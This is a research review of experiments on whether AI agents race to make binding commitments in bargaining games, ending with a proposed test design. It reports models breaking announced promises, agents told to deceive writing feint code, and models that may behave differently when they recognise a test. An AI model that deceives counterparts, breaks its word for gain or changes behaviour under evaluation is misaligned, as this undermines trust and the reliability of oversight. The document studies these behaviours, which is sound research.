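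Researchers could test the predictor problem by pairing a stronger model with a weaker one and letting the stronger model read the weaker one's reasoning before responding. If the weaker model gained more from committing first as its opponent improved, the stronger model's advantage in prediction would be making it easier to exploit. A shrinking gain would mean that stronger models were learning when to ignore what they predict.

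Laboratory games can't show whether AI agents will come to lose less by carrying out threats in the real world, because the experimenter sets the losses. Outside the laboratory, the losses depend on how well people and other AIs can retaliate. If defences improve as fast as the means of attack, larger threats needn't make agents more likely to commit, though each clash between committed agents would do more damage.

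## What learned agents do when given commitment devices

An agent in a bargain has reasons to commit early and reasons to wait, and experiments can show which of these sway trained agents. Researchers have given language models and other trained agents contracts, mediators, programs that read each other, and the chance to make promises, mostly to find out whether these devices help agents cooperate. An experiment can reveal a race to commit only if agents can also gain at another's expense by committing first, choose when to commit, and make commitments that conflict.

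### Devices that need everyone's consent

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It uses four *social dilemmas*, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if nobody does. The four are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a game in which three players decide whether to pay into a shared pool, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense.

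The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models, game and device three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Without a device, all the models except GPT-4o acted selfishly almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the shared-pool game.

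Two of the devices bind the players. In the contract version, each model writes a contract that transfers points between players depending on what they do. The models vote on the proposals, and the players then decide whether to accept the winning contract. In the mediator version, the models propose and choose a mediator in the same way. The mediator acts for any player who hands over the decision, following a published rule that depends on which players have done so.

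The other two devices only give the players a memory. In one, a player meets the same partner repeatedly. In the other, the player changes partners every round and sees a record of how the new partner has behaved.

The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

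| Device | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Record of past behaviour, changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made behaviour slightly worse without a device and much better with one. Part of the improvement came from removing models that used the devices badly, such as GPT-4o, which averaged only 0.24 with mediators.

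Tewolde and colleagues also proved that rational players could sustain full cooperation under all four kinds of device, though everyone acting selfishly is still an equilibrium under each. The theory therefore doesn't explain why contracts did so much better than records of past behaviour. One likely reason is that a single good contract makes everyone's decision easy. In the shared-pool game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as the selfish move, whatever the other players did.

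These averages combine unequal results. With contracts, the Gemini model that didn't reason averaged 1.14, while Claude averaged 0.56. Since full cooperation gives the largest total, a model can score above 1 only if another gets less than a full share. Tewolde and colleagues report that Claude was sometimes too nice to models that occasionally acted selfishly. So a model could gain at another's expense, but it did so because its partner was generous, not because it committed first.

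The consent requirement is deliberate. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player can make them without the other's agreement. Later researchers therefore studied other arrangements, including contracts that take effect only once the players accept them. Requiring acceptance helps players cooperate, but it also removes the one-sided commitments that a race depends on.

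*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared promises that players could break with contracts that a program always enforced. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each must pay a chip of the right colour to enter a square. One starts with nearly all red chips and the other with nearly all blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing. Players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but they can refuse when the time comes.

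Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. Each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards, once per board for each type of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played five times. Without contracts, the players broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. These rates include cases where a player had run out of chips.

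In the enforced version, the players first had up to eight turns to agree on which squares each would supply chips for. Another language model turned the deal into a precise list, and if both players accepted it, a program moved the chips automatically. A player who couldn't supply the promised chips scored zero. Enforcement raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

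A looser contract hurt the players on those boards. When a model reread the negotiation at each move and judged whether the deal covered that move, both players finished only 46% of the time. The players agreed to cover about as many squares as before, but they made fewer additional trades, often explaining that the contract already gave them what they needed. Flexible commitments may therefore be harder for agents to use as well as to verify.

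On half of the boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Enforced deals about squares raised the average score of the player who needed help by 68% but did not significantly change the other player's. The player who could finish alone had the better bargaining position but rarely gained from it. Wyse and colleagues suggest this is because it would have had to plan a new route and negotiate for it at the same time.

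Bargaining was harsher when the players negotiated over points instead of squares. On 39% of these lopsided boards, only one player received any points from the other. When the stronger player made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it secured 7.4 more points on average than it promised in return. Such an offer resembles a commitment, but the player could still revise it. The tactic may not have caused the gain, since a player may issue ultimatums mainly when its position is already good.

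Language models learn about contracts from human text, so agents that start without such knowledge are a useful comparison. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. In each round, every agent proposes its next move, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the device carries out the proposals. Otherwise, they all move freely.

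Across ten training runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to betray each other when they had no joint commitment. Agents trained without the commitment device also ended up betraying each other, as did agents that could only agree on payments.

Zhu and colleagues then tried a game with more conflict. In any single round, either both agents get 0, or one gains 2 and the other loses 1, so no single-round deal can help both. Once the agents could commit to several rounds at a time, they learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 a round. In a shared-pool game with groups of up to ten, agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans. For that test, the training method also penalised proposals that would leave anyone worse off than acting alone, so the result isn't due to the commitment device alone.

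In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to commit to plans in which they defected while their partner cooperated. They refused plans in which the roles were reversed, and this ability to refuse protected each agent from exploitation.

In all three experiments, nobody can bind the other side to a bad deal by acting quickly. If the players disagree, a vote picks one proposal or they carry on without a commitment, so they never make incompatible binding commitments. Zhu and colleagues list this among the advantages of their design. The agents also can't choose when to bind themselves. Players in the board game have several turns to negotiate, but neither can commit alone during that time. The experiments show that trained agents can make good use of agreed commitments, but they don't test whether agents would race to commit first.

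An agent could restart the race by binding itself before the negotiation begins. If both players first commit to rejecting any contract that gives them less than 8 out of a gain of 10, they can't agree on a contract. As in the earlier example of the pie of ten, they lose the gain but suffer no further damage. Requiring consent therefore prevents a race only if agents can't make commitments elsewhere.

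### Programs that models write for themselves

In the program games described earlier, each side can commit without the other's consent. To play well, a model has to understand its opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability in LLMs using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

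| Model | Original code | Code with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |

Accuracy fell only slightly when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in the code with a random string, so the models weren't merely recognising famous strategies by their labels. The models made more mistakes on programs that use chance.

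These scores are good, but below the 90% suggested earlier as the level where verification would start to prevent more races than it causes. The test is also easier than the task a bargainer would face. It consists of one yes-or-no question about one simple opponent, and the programs come from a public library whose contributors had no reason to mislead a reader. A bargainer would need to know how a program responds to many possible demands, including demands its author hoped nobody would test.

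Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had Kimi K2 agents write their own programs. They told some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. In each of ten runs, a pair of agents went through ten rounds of revision. Each program could read the other while they played, and between rounds each agent could study the other's previous code and rewrite its own.

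They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players moved around a grid collecting coins and lost points when the other player took their coins. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs.

- *Cooperative agents* mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program. They also copied parts of it more than the others did, and rarely tried to exploit it.
- *Deceptive agents* made the most attempts at exploitation. They were the only ones that often wrote feints, code meant mainly to mislead the reader.
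- *Selfish agents* switched between exploitation and defence as the opportunity arose.

About 90% of the revisions showed some response to the opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents gained little from deception and didn't do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and often ended up as versions of tit for tat. They also read the opponent's code less and relied more on the opponent's past behavior. In a simulation of long-run competition, selfish agents took over the coin game, while either cooperative or deceptive agents could become established in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

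This experiment comes closer to a race than the contract studies, because an unfair program could in principle have benefited the agent that submitted it. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both betray. A lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Suppose one agent submits a program that always betrays unless the opponent's program cooperates in all ten rounds, in which case it betrays in six and cooperates in four.

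An opponent that complies gets 12, while one that resists gets at most 10, so it does better to comply. The first agent then gets 42. Each would have got 30 if both had cooperated throughout. If both agents submit the unfair program, neither program meets the other's condition, so both betray in every round and each gets only 10.

So one agent could gain at the other's expense, and two commitments could conflict. But the agents in the experiment can't choose when to commit. They submit their programs for each round together, so neither can publish early and make the other respond before that round is played. Each program also lasts for only one round of revision. An agent could keep submitting the same unfair program and wait for the other to adapt, but that would be closer to building a reputation than to making a lasting commitment. The classification doesn't distinguish programs of this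 kind from other attempts at exploitation.

### Written strategies that punish each other

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced program code with short documents in plain English. One player, the *dictator*, either shares a sum of money equally with the other player or takes it all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. One strategy, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it if their roles were reversed.

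Glass prepared nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what each would do against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The Mirror strategy earned the most, the strategy that always takes earned the least, and the one that always shares came second to last. No model chose a strategy for itself, so the game shows how reliably models interpret commitments but not which ones they would make.

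Even Mirror needs some interpretation. When it meets a copy of itself, each copy shares if the other would, which is equally consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Claude concluded that they would share, partly because Mirror resembled tit for tat. A language model can thus resolve a circular commitment that a program that followed the text literally couldn't. But Glass used the same model to interpret both sides. If each agent relied on its own interpreter, the two interpreters could read the commitments differently, and one agent could share while the other took.

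Two of the other strategies show how well-meant commitments can conflict. Both share with strategies that return the favour and punish those that always take, but they treat unconditional sharers differently. The Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional sharers because their generosity supports exploiters. Chivalry protects them by taking from any strategy that would take from them. When the two meet, each treats the other as an offender and takes everything it can. On Glass's payoff scale, each gets 4.11 from the two encounters instead of the 6.87 it would get if they shared, a loss of 40%.

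The clash resembles the war in Kokotajlo's essay between two AGIs that have slightly different ideas of bullying. Neither strategy is greedy, and they agree about almost everything except how to treat a third party. But Glass selected them for the tournament, so the result shows that such pairs exist but is little evidence of how often agents would adopt them. Limiting the choice to sharing everything equally or taking it all also exaggerates the damage. Glass estimates that milder punishments would reduce the loss by more than a factor of ten.

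Timing plays no part in the tournament, since all the strategies are in place from the start. An agent also couldn't gain much by publishing a simple refusal to share, because every strategy that looks for reciprocity would then take from it. But the starting mix mattered in a simulation where successful strategies spread. In about 80% of random starts, the unconditional sharers died out and the population settled on a group that included the Cooperation coalition. In the rest, it settled on a group in which Chivalry protected the unconditional sharers, which happened only when Chivalry had a clear head start.

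An agent that cares which norm wins could therefore have a reason to spread its own early. This race to set a standard might be fairly harmless. Both outcomes gave almost the same total welfare, so most agents would lose little if the other norm won. The danger would be greatest while both norms were common and their followers kept meeting.

### Announcements that bind nobody

Agents will often announce what they intend to do without any device that holds them to it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 did what they had announced. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, with 20 trials in each of 126 conditions. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement in a fixed order, and then acted after seeing all the announcements.

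How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. In groups where every player was the same model, GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in the diner's dilemma, where a shared bill tempts everyone to order an expensive meal, but only 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude never broke its word in that second game, but it did so 61.9% of the time in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or all of them lose. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game where players choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if less than half the group attends.

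In the games with the highest rates, the private plans already described the break for more than 90% of the broken announcements. If the plans are a fair guide to how the models decided, the models were not usually changing their minds after hearing from the others.

Agents can break an announcement without trying to exploit anyone. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents announced expensive meals and then nearly always ordered cheap ones, which left all five better off. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements at almost the same rate, but they ordered expensive meals and ended up with the poor result that standard theory predicts.

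Some models became more honest with experience. Every Claude agent broke its word in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteer's dilemma, where the rate at which it broke its word rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues think it learned to leave the volunteering to others once they had shown that they were willing to do it.

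The volunteer's dilemma and the bar game resemble Chicken in that an agent can gain by convincing the others of what it will do. An agent that convinces them it won't volunteer leaves volunteering to them, and one that convinces them it will go to the bar gives them a reason to stay home. Binding announcements would be valuable in both games, and two of them could easily conflict. But the announcements in these experiments weren't binding, and the experimenters fixed the order in which the agents made them. In a companion study of one-shot games, Shi and colleagues also chose what the agents announced, so the agents had even less to choose.

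The most relevant finding for commitment races comes from groups that mixed different models, where some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The agents could see everyone's past announcements and actions, so this information alone wasn't enough to correct the misunderstanding.

An agent that takes announcements too seriously lets others get the benefits of commitment without committing. In the earlier pie-of-ten example, yielding can be the better choice even when the chance that the other side has really committed is just over 20%. A rival could then bluff most of the time and still get its way. If announcements work like this, agents may hurry to announce their demands even when they can't commit to them.

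Mistaking a genuine commitment for talk is more destructive than mistaking talk for a commitment. An agent that does so may refuse to give way, and the two agents then collide even if neither rushed to commit. A shared format for genuine commitments that agents couldn't use for ordinary announcements would reduce this risk. So would training models from different developers to interpret announcements the same way.

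### Self-interest and newer models

The OpenAI and Anthropic models that played these games are not those companies' newest. Glass used two newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but only to interpret strategies. The models in the board game and the program-writing experiment are mostly older than those that Tewolde and colleagues tested. The exact rates of cooperation and promise-breaking may therefore already be out of date.

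The reasons models gave for cooperating may be more lasting. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the written reasoning behind the models' decisions. With contracts and mediators, the most common reasons for cooperating were to increase the model's own payoff and to follow equilibrium play. The models acted selfishly without a device and cooperated when a device made cooperation profitable. If a different device made it profitable to commit first and demand most of the gains, the same reasoning would lead them to do that.

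That inference gives some support to Kokotajlo's concern, but the support is weaker because the experimenters had told the models to care only about their own points. An agent with broader instructions might weigh the other side's losses too. Models may also fail to notice an advantage. The stronger players in the board game seldom profited from deals about squares, although they did well with ultimatums about points. If this was because planning a route while negotiating is difficult, as Wyse and colleagues suggest, more capable models should find such advantages more often.

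Newer models might also reach better agreements and read each other's programs more accurately, but higher scores on these tests would be weak evidence against a race. The contract experiments reward agents for proposing and accepting good deals, and an agent can excel at both and still be quick to bind itself when the rules allow it.

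## How to test whether agents hurry to commit

Economists have run experiments in which people choose when to bind themselves, using a game that Hamilton and Slutsky proposed in 1990. Two firms each choose how much to produce, in either period 1 or period 2. A firm that chooses in period 1 binds itself without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits until period 2 sees what its rival did in period 1 before choosing. Neither sells anything until both have chosen, so the delay itself doesn't reduce a firm's profit.

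### People who could choose when to commit

*To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999; journal version 2002) tested the game on 70 students in Berlin. The price was 30 minus total output, and each unit cost 6 to make. If both firms produced 8, each earned 64. If one committed to 12 and the other waited, the waiting firm's best reply was 6, and the two earned 72 and 36 respectively. If both committed to 12, the price only covered the cost, so both earned nothing, much like two agents who each demand too much of a pie and get none of it.

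Hamilton and Slutsky's theory predicts that one firm will commit to 12 and the other will wait, though it doesn't determine which. Both could instead commit to 8 straight away, but waiting is at least as good for each firm. A firm that waits still earns 64 if its rival waits or commits to 8, and it can cut back to 6 if its rival commits to 12.

The students met a randomly chosen partner each round. Thirty of them played 30 rounds and could choose any whole number from 3 to 15. The other forty played ten rounds and could choose only 6, 8 or 12.

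| | Quantities from 3 to 15 | Only 6, 8 or 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Players who committed in period 1 | 61% | 34% |
| Markets where one firm led and the other gave way | 5% | 5% |
| Markets where both firms produced 8 | 14% | 45% |
| Markets where both tried to lead | 5% | 0% |
| Average earnings from committing to 8 | 59 | 61 |
| Average earnings from committing to 12 | 33 | 52 |
| Average earnings from waiting | 54 | 63 |

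The predicted outcome was rare in both versions, partly because followers retaliated. On the trend line Huck and colleagues fitted to the last 15 rounds of the longer version, a follower responds to a commitment of 12 by producing about 9.9 instead of the predicted 6. The leader then earns about 25 instead of 72, and the follower about 21 instead of 36. One student committed to 12 in half the rounds, gave up, and committed to 8 in each of the last ten. Another, who nearly always waited, copied the leader's quantity every time but once.

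Leading therefore paid badly, so these players had little reason to race for it. Their timing did roughly follow the earnings. Most committed early in the longer version, where a modest early commitment earned more than waiting, and most waited in the shorter version, where waiting earned the most. But the two versions also differed in length and number of options, so this is weak evidence that the earnings caused the difference in timing.

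In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) used a variant in which hurrying should always earn a firm more. Each firm first announced a period and had to keep to it, and both firms learned the order before choosing quantities. In theory, picking period 1 rather than period 2 raises a firm's earnings from 64 to 72 if its rival picks period 2, and from 36 to 64 if its rival picks period 1. Yet among players who changed partners, the share picking period 1 rose only from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. Among players who kept the same partner, it stayed near 50%.

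In the earlier experiment, players had committed early 56%, 65% and 62% of the time over the same thirds. In theory, players had much more reason to hurry in the new game, but their timing was nearly the same. Retaliation again explains part of this. When partners changed, leaders and followers both earned less than firms that moved together. The published version, *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2006), concludes that, given how people actually responded to leaders, the game was closer to one in which each player wants to move when the other does. Fonseca and colleagues also cite Tykocinski and Ruffle, who found that people often put off a decision even when they learn nothing by waiting.

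Limited reasoning could also explain the Berlin results. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) modelled players who think only a few steps ahead and believe that others think fewer steps than they do. With a realistic average number of steps, the model rules out the leader-follower outcome. It predicts markets where both firms choose 8, sometimes after a delay, and early commitments between 8 and 12.

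If people retaliate because they dislike unfair treatment, AI agents that care only about their own points may not retaliate, in which case leading would be an advantage. If people simply don't think far enough ahead, agents that think further could behave more as Hamilton and Slutsky predicted. Teo found that larger language models reason through more steps, so the second possibility is worth checking.

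Neither experiment measured racing as defined earlier, because neither had a version in which only one player could commit and could choose when. The closest comparison is an earlier experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann in which one player always led. Those leaders produced 10.2 units on average. In the later experiment, players who committed early produced 9.2. So a rival's ability to commit may have led people to produce less, but the comparison doesn't show whether it led them to commit sooner.

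Bargaining experiments don't fill the gap. Chlaß and Miettinen decided when their players could commit, and so did Poulsen. Hörtnagl (2019) still described experimental work on the effects of commitment as scarce.

### Language models that chose when to attack

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to let language models or reinforcement learners choose when to bind themselves in Chicken or in dividing a pie. The experiments with contracts and programs fixed the timing in advance. The closest study lets models choose when to attack.

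In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model play a game of up to ten periods. In each period, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. From best to worst for an agent, the outcomes were attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being the only one not to attack. Each model played 20 games under each set of rules.

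| Rules | Games ending in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 0.5 |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents who can exchange messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 0.03 |

When two agents played a game of unknown length, almost every war began in the first period. Many of the models' private explanations described striking first as a precaution, which resembles the fear behind a commitment race. But attacking was the better choice in any single period whatever the other agent did, so an agent could attack immediately without being afraid. Mutual attack was also better than being the only victim, whereas in Chicken a crash is the worst result. Testing whether fear of the rival caused the haste would require games in which only one agent can attack.

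The models didn't always act at the first opportunity. When they knew the game had ten periods, every game ended in war, but peace lasted longer than in the other versions. Messages made war less common, even though promises weren't binding.

### Evaluations of hasty commitments

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in bargaining that leave everyone at least as well off. One evaluation will check whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Doing so would count as a failure even if the user had asked for the commitment.

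Other evaluations will test the reasoning behind such choices by checking whether models misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, reason badly about the other side's incentives, or treat disputed theory as settled. The one most relevant to commitment races gives a model a high-stakes decision, enough time and suitable tools, then checks whether it looks for relevant information before committing.

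The tests would start as conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and later use more elaborate simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy. The agenda links to a preliminary example but gives no failure rates. A follow-up guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), describes a workflow and gives DiGiovanni's rough view of what counts as a clear failure.

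DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. He still expects to learn from repeating and improving the tests. He is cautious about using the results to change models, because an intervention meant to prevent bad commitments could have large harmful side effects. This risk is one reason the evaluations target narrow mistakes instead of a model's whole style of bargaining.

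These evaluations could show that a model commits carelessly, but without a control they can't show that it is racing.

### A division game with a control

The lopsided bargaining problem from earlier is a good basis for a test, because the standard theories of fairness disagree about it. Agents A and B can reach payoffs of (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 0), or mixtures of these. The experimenters multiply all the payoffs by a scale that is equally likely to be 0.6, 1 or 1.4. The game lasts ten rounds, and the agents learn the scale after round 5. In each round, a coin toss decides who acts first.

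An agent can use its turn to permanently commit to a minimum payoff. The other agent then takes the best payoff that remains or refuses. If neither has committed by the end, they negotiate by message. Both get nothing if they fail to agree or if either demands more than the scale allows.

Suppose each agent accepts any demand that leaves it at least a fifth of its best possible payoff. The averages are then as follows.

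| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commits, and they use a textbook solution | 6 to 6.7 | 6.7 to 8 |
| A commits before learning the scale | 6 | 4 |
| A commits after learning the scale | 9 | 2 |
| B commits before learning the scale | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| B commits after learning the scale | 2 | 9.3 |

An agent that commits before learning the scale does best by demanding what suits a scale of 1. If the scale turns out to be 0.6, that demand can't be met and both agents get nothing.

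In the control, only one agent can commit. If that agent is A, it should wait to learn the scale and get 9. When both can commit and both wait to learn the scale, each is equally likely to act first, so A averages 5.5 and B about 5.7. Committing immediately gets A 6 and B 6.2. Whichever agent acts first in round 1 should therefore commit before learning the scale, although both would do better by negotiating. An agent is racing if it commits this early when its rival can also commit, but waits when its rival can't.

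Experimenters can then vary four settings separately.

- *Delay*: the other agent sees a commitment immediately, or one or three rounds later. With a delay, both can commit before either knows about the other. Two blind commitments of the sizes above fit together only when the scale is 1.4.
- *Visibility*: the other agent learns of a commitment with a stated probability. If a collision costs each agent 10 and an unseen commitment always causes one, A gains from an informed demand only when B sees it at least 84% to 88% of the time. Settings of 60% and 99% would fall on either side of that range.
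- *Fee*: the device is free or takes a small part of the agent's payoff.
- *Damage*: a collision wastes the pie or also hurts both agents.

The main measure is *haste*, the average round in which an agent commits in the control minus the average round in which it commits when both agents can. Experimenters should separately count the agents that never commit, because leaving them out would make the agents that do commit look typical. They should also record the share of games with incompatible demands and how often agents yield to a commitment. Before each game, they could ask each agent to predict what its counterpart will do.

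Small experiments would miss moderate effects. A researcher needs about 300 games in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in blind commitments from 20% to 30%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 20 games per version, the researcher could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

Each model should play against its own generation and against older and newer ones, so that the test can measure change across generations. Games between copies of one model aren't enough, because a model that expects its copy to do whatever it does has a reason to hold back. People should play the same game for comparison, since the experiments with firms suggest people would retaliate against large demands.

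### What each side predicts

The predictions below are inferences from the two sides' arguments. They assume that commitments are visible and that collisions do moderate damage.

| Measure | If agents feel pressure to commit first | If capable agents stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments before learning the scale | Much more common than in the control | About as rare as in the control |
| Effect of a longer delay | More collisions | Few collisions at any delay |
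| Responses to an informed demand for 9 | Usually accepted | Refused often enough that it brings A less than negotiating |
| Newer generations | Haste persists or grows | Haste falls towards zero |

In the third row, a demand that would give A a payoff of 9 is worse than negotiating if B accepts it less than about 70% of the time. If B accepts more often than that and haste is still low, the agents are overlooking a profitable move that a more capable model might find. Low haste with frequent refusal would be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

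Kokotajlo's concern is about agents that weigh only consequences, so finding that newer models hurry less to commit wouldn't be enough to refute it. If he is right, agents told to maximise their own payoff should hurry more than agents whose instructions leave the goal open. If even the agents told to maximise their payoff stopped hurrying, there would be much less reason for his concern.

DiGiovanni's argument implies instead that collisions will depend on what agents believe about each other. Models from different developers should forecast each other less accurately and collide more often. Offering agents the free information described earlier would test his claim that they may choose not to look at it.

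Haste and collisions may also occur separately. If agents rushed to commit but usually yielded to whoever committed first, the race would be real but much of the danger would be gone. If they waited and then made incompatible demands, the problem would be disagreement about fairness rather than hurry.

### How the results could mislead

Language models have probably been trained on text about Chicken, Schelling's arguments and perhaps commitment races, so a model might throw out the steering wheel because that is the famous answer. Experimenters can present the same payoffs as an unfamiliar story, such as two repair firms dividing contracts, and compare the results with a version that names the game. A large difference would show that the model is relying on remembered text. But later agents will be trained on this literature too, so the version that names the game is also informative.

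A prompt can also suggest the answer. If it describes the commitment device at length but barely mentions negotiating, a model may take this as a cue to use the device. Chupilkin's agents had only two options, and he warns that other prompts might produce effects of a different size. Testing several neutral descriptions would help, as would adding a second device that is equally prominent but does nothing useful. The control also removes the effect of any general tendency to act early or late, if that tendency is the same in both versions.

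Models may recognise that they are in a test and behave more carefully, or treat the points as a game and behave more recklessly. Placing the bargain inside a longer piece of work, such as arranging a supply contract, makes the test less obvious. Experimenters can also search the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If haste varies a lot with how realistic the setting seems, results from simple games are a poor guide to how the model would behave in a real negotiation.

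The hardest difference to account for is between today's models and agents that can alter themselves. In the test, the experimenters supply a device that both sides trust completely. An agent that could rewrite its own code might bind itself before any negotiation began, and its rival might doubt that the change was permanent. A closer test would let each model choose how much to learn about its rival, then write fixed instructions for a successor that plays in its place. A model would be hurrying if it bound its successor while knowing less about the rival than in the control.

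Even in this version, the experimenters set the rules. Outside the test, an agent might look for a way to commit that nobody had offered it, and a test that supplies the device can't measure how hard it would look. If today's models hurried to commit, that would show that trained agents can race when someone gives them the means. Finding no hurry would be weaker evidence about later agents, unless the result held across several generations of models that were increasingly able to see what they could gain by committing first.
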